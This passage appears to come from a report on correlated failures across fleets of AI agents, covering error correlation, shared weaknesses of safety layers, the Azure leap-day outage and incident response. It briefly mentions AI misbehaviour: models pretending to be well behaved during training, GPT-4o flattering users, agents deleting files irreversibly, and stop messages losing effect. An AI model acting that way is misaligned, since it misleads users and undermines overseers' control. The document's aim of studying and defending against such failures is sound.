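Asking a second and third model for a forecast may add very little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, averaging the three models reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters would. Correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people equivalent to roughly two independent forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research,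 which may have used easier or harder questions.

Voting can even do worse than relying on one model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

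In programming, majority voting helps, but much less than it would if programs failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* tested 12 models on 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independent failures.

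In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, voting reduced failures overall but did much less about mistakes that many programs shared, which are the kind a shared trigger would set off. Single programs failed on an average of 387 out of a million inputs, and groups of three that voted failed on 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single programs' failures, and two good ones could always outvote it. To find the smallest circle around three points, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. A group in which two programs had this fault still failed.

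The evidence on agents is similar. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, two copies of one model both failed 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. When a model from another company replaced one copy, the figure was still 79%.

Models with separate origins can also fail together if they use the same faulty data or tools, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* proves that even agents with different models and nothing in common can fail together when they respond to each other's actions, as traders do when they sell because others are selling.

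None of these studies measured how often different models take harmful actions in response to the same trigger. A second model might help more against an odd reaction to one date than against a common misunderstanding, because in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, two models did well or badly on the same days barely more often than chance would predict. It won't help if the fault is in the scheduler that both models use.

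### What a mixed fleet gains

Suppose each model has a 10% chance of a serious date flaw next year, and the shop can run its fleet on one model or split it evenly between two. In the last row, a model with the flaw has a 50% chance that the other model has it too:

| Fleet | No agents affected | 5,000 affected | All 10,000 affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Two models, separate flaws | 81% | 18% | 1% |
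| Two models, overlapping flaws | 85% | 10% | 5% |

The average is 1,000 affected agents in every case. A second model makes some failure more likely but a total failure less likely, so it is worth having if the shop can survive losing half its agents but not all of them. It also roughly doubles the testing, because every date sweep, replay and update has to cover both models.

Using the second model as a checker has a different weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Before relying on a checker, the operator can give it harmful actions that the first model took in tests and count how many it stops.

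### Layers with the same weakness

Companies often combine several safety techniques in the hope that one will work when another fails. Dung and Mai (2026) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the chance of failure is still 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

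They then checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current models: training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to train a stronger one. Five of the seven conditions could make all three fail. For example, a model might learn early in training to pretend to be well behaved, or judging a task might turn out to be about as hard as doing it.

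Dung and Mai list another weakness that six of the seven techniques share. A model may behave well in situations like those in its training and badly when conditions change. An operator whose model has had two kinds of safety training therefore shouldn't count them as two separate protections against an unfamiliar date or event.

The researchers based the comparison on their own judgment, without experiments, and the paper isn't fully consistent. Its table lists this last weakness for a technique that adjusts a model's internal activity, but its discussion describes the technique as free of it. The paper also leaves out monitoring and other controls outside the model. The weaknesses shared by the three techniques that need few resources are better supported, because the table and the text agree on them.

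Dung and Mai conclude that adding a less reliable safeguard can reduce risk more than adding a reliable one if it fails under different conditions from the first safeguard. Suppose the first safeguard fails 1% of the time. Adding a second that fails 1% of the time, always on the same occasions as the first, leaves the risk at 1%. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, cuts the risk to 0.2%.

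Permissions, backups and caps don't depend on the model's training, but they can share a weakness. If they all take the time from one server, and that server jumps to 2038, the backup software could delete every copy as out of date. Staff logins could expire at the same moment and lock out the people who would have to restore the data. An operator can look for such weaknesses by building an isolated copy of the system, including the safeguards, giving it a false date and checking which safeguards still work.

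## Stop and repair the fleet after a trigger has fired

Most large computer systems restart failed copies automatically. This works well when the fault is limited to one copy, but when every copy has the same fault, recovery can spread the failure. That happened to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, on leap day in 2012.

### How Azure's recovery system spread the fault

Azure's customers run their software on virtual machines, simulated computers that share physical servers. Microsoft manages the servers in clusters of about 1,000. According to Microsoft, each new virtual machine began by creating a security certificate valid for a year. On 29 February 2012, new machines tried to create certificates ending on 29 February 2013, a date that doesn't exist. The program that creates certificates then shut down.

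Virtual machines that had started earlier already had certificates and kept running. But if a new one didn't connect within 25 minutes, its server restarted it, and it failed again. After three failures in a row, the server's software reported a hardware fault. Azure then took the server out of service and moved its virtual machines to healthy servers. Each one needed a new certificate there, so virtual machines that had been working failed too.

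Suppose each server had five virtual machines and Azure moved each one to a different server. One bad server would lead to five more after 75 minutes, then 25, 125 and 625. Most of a 1,000-server cluster would be out of service within about six hours.

Azure had a safeguard against this. When too many servers in a cluster appeared faulty, it stopped automatic recovery and updates there and left the repair to staff. The times below are in UTC:

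| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:00, 29 February | New virtual machines start to fail |
| 01:15 | The safeguard stops recovery in clusters that were receiving an update |
| 01:45 | Operations staff become aware of the problem |
| 02:38 | Developers find the bug |
| 02:55 | Microsoft disables customer management worldwide |
| 10:11 | A repair works on one live cluster, and Microsoft sends it to others |
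| 10:47 | A different repair disconnects seven clusters |
| 13:23 | Customer management is back in most clusters |
| 16:00 | The seven clusters are mostly working |
| 10:15, 1 March | All services are healthy |

Microsoft had never disabled management worldwide before. For more than ten hours, most customers couldn't start, change or stop their applications. But applications already running could continue, and no customer could accidentally replace a working machine with one that would fail. Microsoft estimated that day that the problem affected fewer than 3.8% of hosted services (Redmond Channel Partner, 2012).

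### The repair that disconnected seven clusters

Microsoft was updating Azure's server software when the leap day began. The old and new versions both contained the bug, so rolling back could not fix it. Developers had to correct the certificate code, and in most clusters they combined the corrected code with the new server software.

For the seven clusters that had only just started the update, Microsoft decided to go back to the older server software and add the corrected certificate code. Engineers tried this on one server, where the virtual machines started and seemed healthy. An ordinary update takes many hours because Azure avoids interrupting all of a customer's machines together, but this time Microsoft changed every server in the seven clusters at once.

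The update included a network component that didn't work with the older software, and nobody had checked whether the virtual machines on the test server could reach the network. Every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its connection, including those the leap-day bug had not affected. Applications in other clusters also failed if they relied on login or messaging services in those seven.

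Microsoft also sent the corrected update to all seven clusters at once. This was easier to justify because the machines were already disconnected, so a second mistake could do less damage. Even so, some servers were left corrupted, and staff spent the rest of the day repairing them by hand. They finished about ten hours after the leap day had ended in UTC, by which time the original bug could no longer cause new failures.

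### Count how many copies do the same unusual thing

The software on each Azure server had information about only that server, and three failures on one server can easily look like bad hardware. But hardware rarely fails on many servers at once, so the number of failures across the cluster was a much better clue to the cause.

An operator of AI agents can use the same clue. Suppose the online shop's 10,000 agents together normally make about one unrequested cancellation of a paid order every ten minutes. The shop sets an alarm to go off when eight different agents do this in one ten-minute period. If the agents act independently, there will be about one false alarm every two years.

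If a trigger makes 3,000 agents each start cancelling one order a minute, the alarm will sound in less than a second. If they start at different times over eight hours, about six will join in each minute, and the alarm will sound within two minutes. A limit on each agent might not be reached by then, because most of the agents that had started would have cancelled only one order.

Staff need consistent records to connect events in different conversations. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) recommends logging the time, the model version, the documents retrieved, the tools used and an identifier for each session. Ordinary software should count the events, so that the count doesn't depend on a model with the same flaw as the fleet.

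Some faults don't produce an action that software can easily count. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update after which GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday and didn't recognize the problem until Sunday. Its pre-release tests had looked good, though some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

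### Pause irreversible actions before investigating

When the alarm sounds, the shop should first pause every action that it can't undo. Suppose it normally issues 60 refunds a minute and pauses them for 20 minutes while staff investigate. The pause delays 1,200 legitimate refunds. If the alarm is real and 3,000 agents are each issuing one wrong refund a minute, the pause prevents 60,000 wrong refunds. Even if a late refund did as much harm as a wrong one, pausing would break even if only one alarm in 50 were real.

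Software can therefore start the pause without waiting for a person. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with five other security agencies, recommends automatically restricting agents' permissions when they behave unexpectedly. The restriction has to be enforced outside the model, because a message telling agents to stop can lose its effect within a few turns, as Anthropic's reminder to Mythos 5 did.

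*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends cancelling a suspect agent's login, blocking its outgoing connections, freezing its queued work and saving its memory for investigators. The Coalition for Secure AI advises copying the evidence before containment. If a fleet is issuing thousands of wrong refunds a minute, staff should pause the refunds first, because holding a refund destroys no evidence. They should then copy the evidence before clearing any memory or restarting anything.

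### Stop the software that restarts and updates agents

The operator also has to switch off automatic restarts, scheduled jobs and updates, which can otherwise bring the fault back. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 25 July 2026 a faulty configuration disrupted logins and other functions in ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and its API. Engineers restored the earlier configuration after about 51 minutes. They tried to block the faulty one, but a bug in the deployment system kept the block from working properly. About an hour and a half later, an automatic deployment installed the faulty configuration again and caused a second outage of 34 minutes.

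Safety systems can also interfere with recovery. Two days earlier, a network failure at an infrastructure provider had disrupted OpenAI's services. After they began to recover, the provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic started dropping legitimate requests, and full recovery took another three hours (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI doesn't say why the protection started. A sudden rise in requests when a fleet returns could look like an attack, so the operator should ask providers about their limits in advance.

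Staff need a way to reach the copies when the usual connection fails. In June 2025, a daily system update disconnected many of the servers that run OpenAI's models. ChatGPT's error rate peaked at about 35%. OpenAI stopped the background updates and reinstalled the affected servers, but it had no emergency tool for quickly restoring their connections, and full recovery took more than 15 hours. OpenAI then turned off automatic daily updates on these servers and planned regular recovery drills.

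These were faults in the software around the models, and none involved agents choosing to do harm. They are good evidence that automatic updates can undo or delay a repair, but they don't show how quickly staff could stop misbehaving agents.

### Why restarting an agent can repeat the fault

A restart clears the agent's current conversation, which helps if the problem was there. It doesn't remove a trigger that the agent will meet again:

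| Trigger | What happens after a restart | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date | The prompt supplies the same date | The faulty code or instruction, or the permission to act |
| A false note in shared memory | The agent loads the note again | The note and anything based on it |
| A web page or file | The agent opens it again | Block it or supply an earlier version |
| A faulty update | The new copy has the same update | Go back, if the older version works under the same conditions |

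A restart can spread a date fault to agents that were working. A Claude Code session that began on 31 December could still have the old date on 1 January, and restarting it would give it the new year. Azure's older virtual machines picked up a date fault this way when recovery moved them and they had to create new certificates.

The Australian guidance recommends being able to return to versions known to behave well. That is sensible after a bad update, but an old version may have behaved well only because it had never encountered the trigger, so staff should test it with the trigger before relying on it.

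Another risk is that an agent restored from a saved point may rely on a fact that is no longer valid, even though nobody has tampered with the saved data. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines such cases. Suppose one of the shop's agents saves its work just before it issues a refund. If staff restore that state an hour later, it may still show the refund as unpaid, and the agent may pay it again. The agent should check the payment records before it continues.

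Cleaning the memory can take longer than finding the first bad note. If an agent saved a false claim that the refund system was broken, another agent may have copied it into a summary, and a third may have used the summary to write new instructions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes between blocking a harmful event, repairing the stored information and repairing everything that came from it. An operator who deletes only the original note has repaired the stored information but still has to correct the summary and the instructions.

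### Find the common input and test the repair

Staff may already suspect a trigger from the log of shared texts. They can test it by giving groups of isolated copies the same job and changing one input for each group. One group gets yesterday's date, another gets an empty memory and a third can't open the suspicious page. If only the group with yesterday's date behaves properly, the date is the likely trigger.

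Microsoft points out that a model may respond to the same prompt differently tomorrow, so engineers can't confirm a repair by rerunning the bad input once. If the fault affects 30% of copies, a single unrepaired copy has a 70% chance of passing. Without a repair, nine independent runs would all pass only about 4% of the time. For a fault that affects 1% of copies, staff need about 300 passing runs to reach similar confidence.

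The trigger has to be present during these tests. If Azure's engineers had tested their repair with the date set to 1 March, the test would have passed even without the repair. Staff repairing a New Year fault on 2 January should set the test copies back to 1 January. They should also test ordinary work, including connections to other services, because a repair can fix the original fault and break something else.

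### Can agents repair their own damage?

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested a system in which agents check for damage after using a tool, try to repair it and write a rule to prevent a repeat. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5 and worked on coding, simulated household tasks and web browsing. Overall, they detected more than 90% of incidents. Checking and responding took 17 to 38 seconds on average, depending on the type of agent.

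The incidents in 18 of the 25 categories of risky coding task were impossible to undo. For example, the system detected all eight cases in which an agent deleted sensitive files, but it could not restore them. This is another reason to pause irreversible actions first.

The system also relies on the agent's own reasoning, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that has the wrong year might also use it to check its work. The researchers tested individual agents, so nobody knows how well the method would work if thousands of copies had the same fault at once. An operator could send a rule written by the first agent to all the others, but writing a rule took 36 to 94 seconds on average, and a bad rule would reach the whole fleet.

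### Stopping everything can also do harm

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, China. Gioino (2026) reported that some stalled on elevated roads and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries. GDN Online reported that the doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos in which other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind.

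A car that stops in a traffic lane is still a hazard. Waymo had its robotaxis park during the San Francisco power cut and returned them to their depots in waves. Software agents need safe stopping points too. If a shop stops an agent between charging a customer and recording the order, the customer pays but gets nothing. *MI9* (2025), which proposes a control system for agents, warns that abrupt shutdown may corrupt an agent's state or set off unexpected recovery behavior.

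The alternative is to isolate only the smallest part of the system that contains the problem. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends this, arguing that operators tend to shut down too much when they can't see which part of an AI system is failing or can't control that part separately. Its examples are hypothetical, but Microsoft reached a similar conclusion after the Azure outage and planned controls that could disable some management functions while leaving others available.

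The shop could hold refunds while its agents continue to answer questions and track parcels. If staff don't know which actions are affected, a wider pause is safer, as long as it doesn't endanger anyone. A hospital whose agents release medicine needs people ready to take over before it switches the agents off. The Australian guidance recommends that agents stop and ask a human reviewer when they are uncertain. In a shared failure, those requests could create the same kind of queue that left Waymo's cars waiting at dark traffic lights.

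An operator can prepare for a shutdown by deciding which functions must continue, who will do them without AI and how long those people can keep up. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing a simulated incident every quarter and holding practical drills that measure response times. A useful drill would also measure how much harm the shutdown causes.

### Bring the agents back in waves

Operators should first restore the services that other systems depend on. Microsoft drew this lesson after login and messaging services failed in 2012. For the shop, the payment records should be working and correct before any agent resumes issuing refunds.

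The shop could then restart 100 agents, followed by 1,000, 5,000 and the rest. The size of the first wave should depend on how common the fault was. If it affected 30% of agents, 100 are plenty. If it affected 1%, a wave of 100 has a 37% chance of showing no failures even if the fault remains, so the shop should start with about 300. It should keep its refund limits in place and give staff time to check the results before the next wave.

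Operators also have to release the waiting work gradually. If refunds stopped for two hours, about 7,200 requests would be waiting. Releasing them all at once could overload the payment service, and some may be bad requests from before the pause. On 14 July 2026, a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its available capacity and caused a 40-minute disruption. Engineers ended it by reversing the change, and OpenAI then began adding limits on how much traffic can move at once (OpenAI, 2026).

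As a quick first step in repairing GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery. It then spent about 24 hours returning to the earlier model, to avoid causing new problems. Free users got the earlier model before paid users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

Each wave of repairs has to last longer than the fault takes to appear. Azure took 75 minutes to classify its first servers as faulty, so a half-hour wave would have seemed successful even if the leap-day bug had remained.
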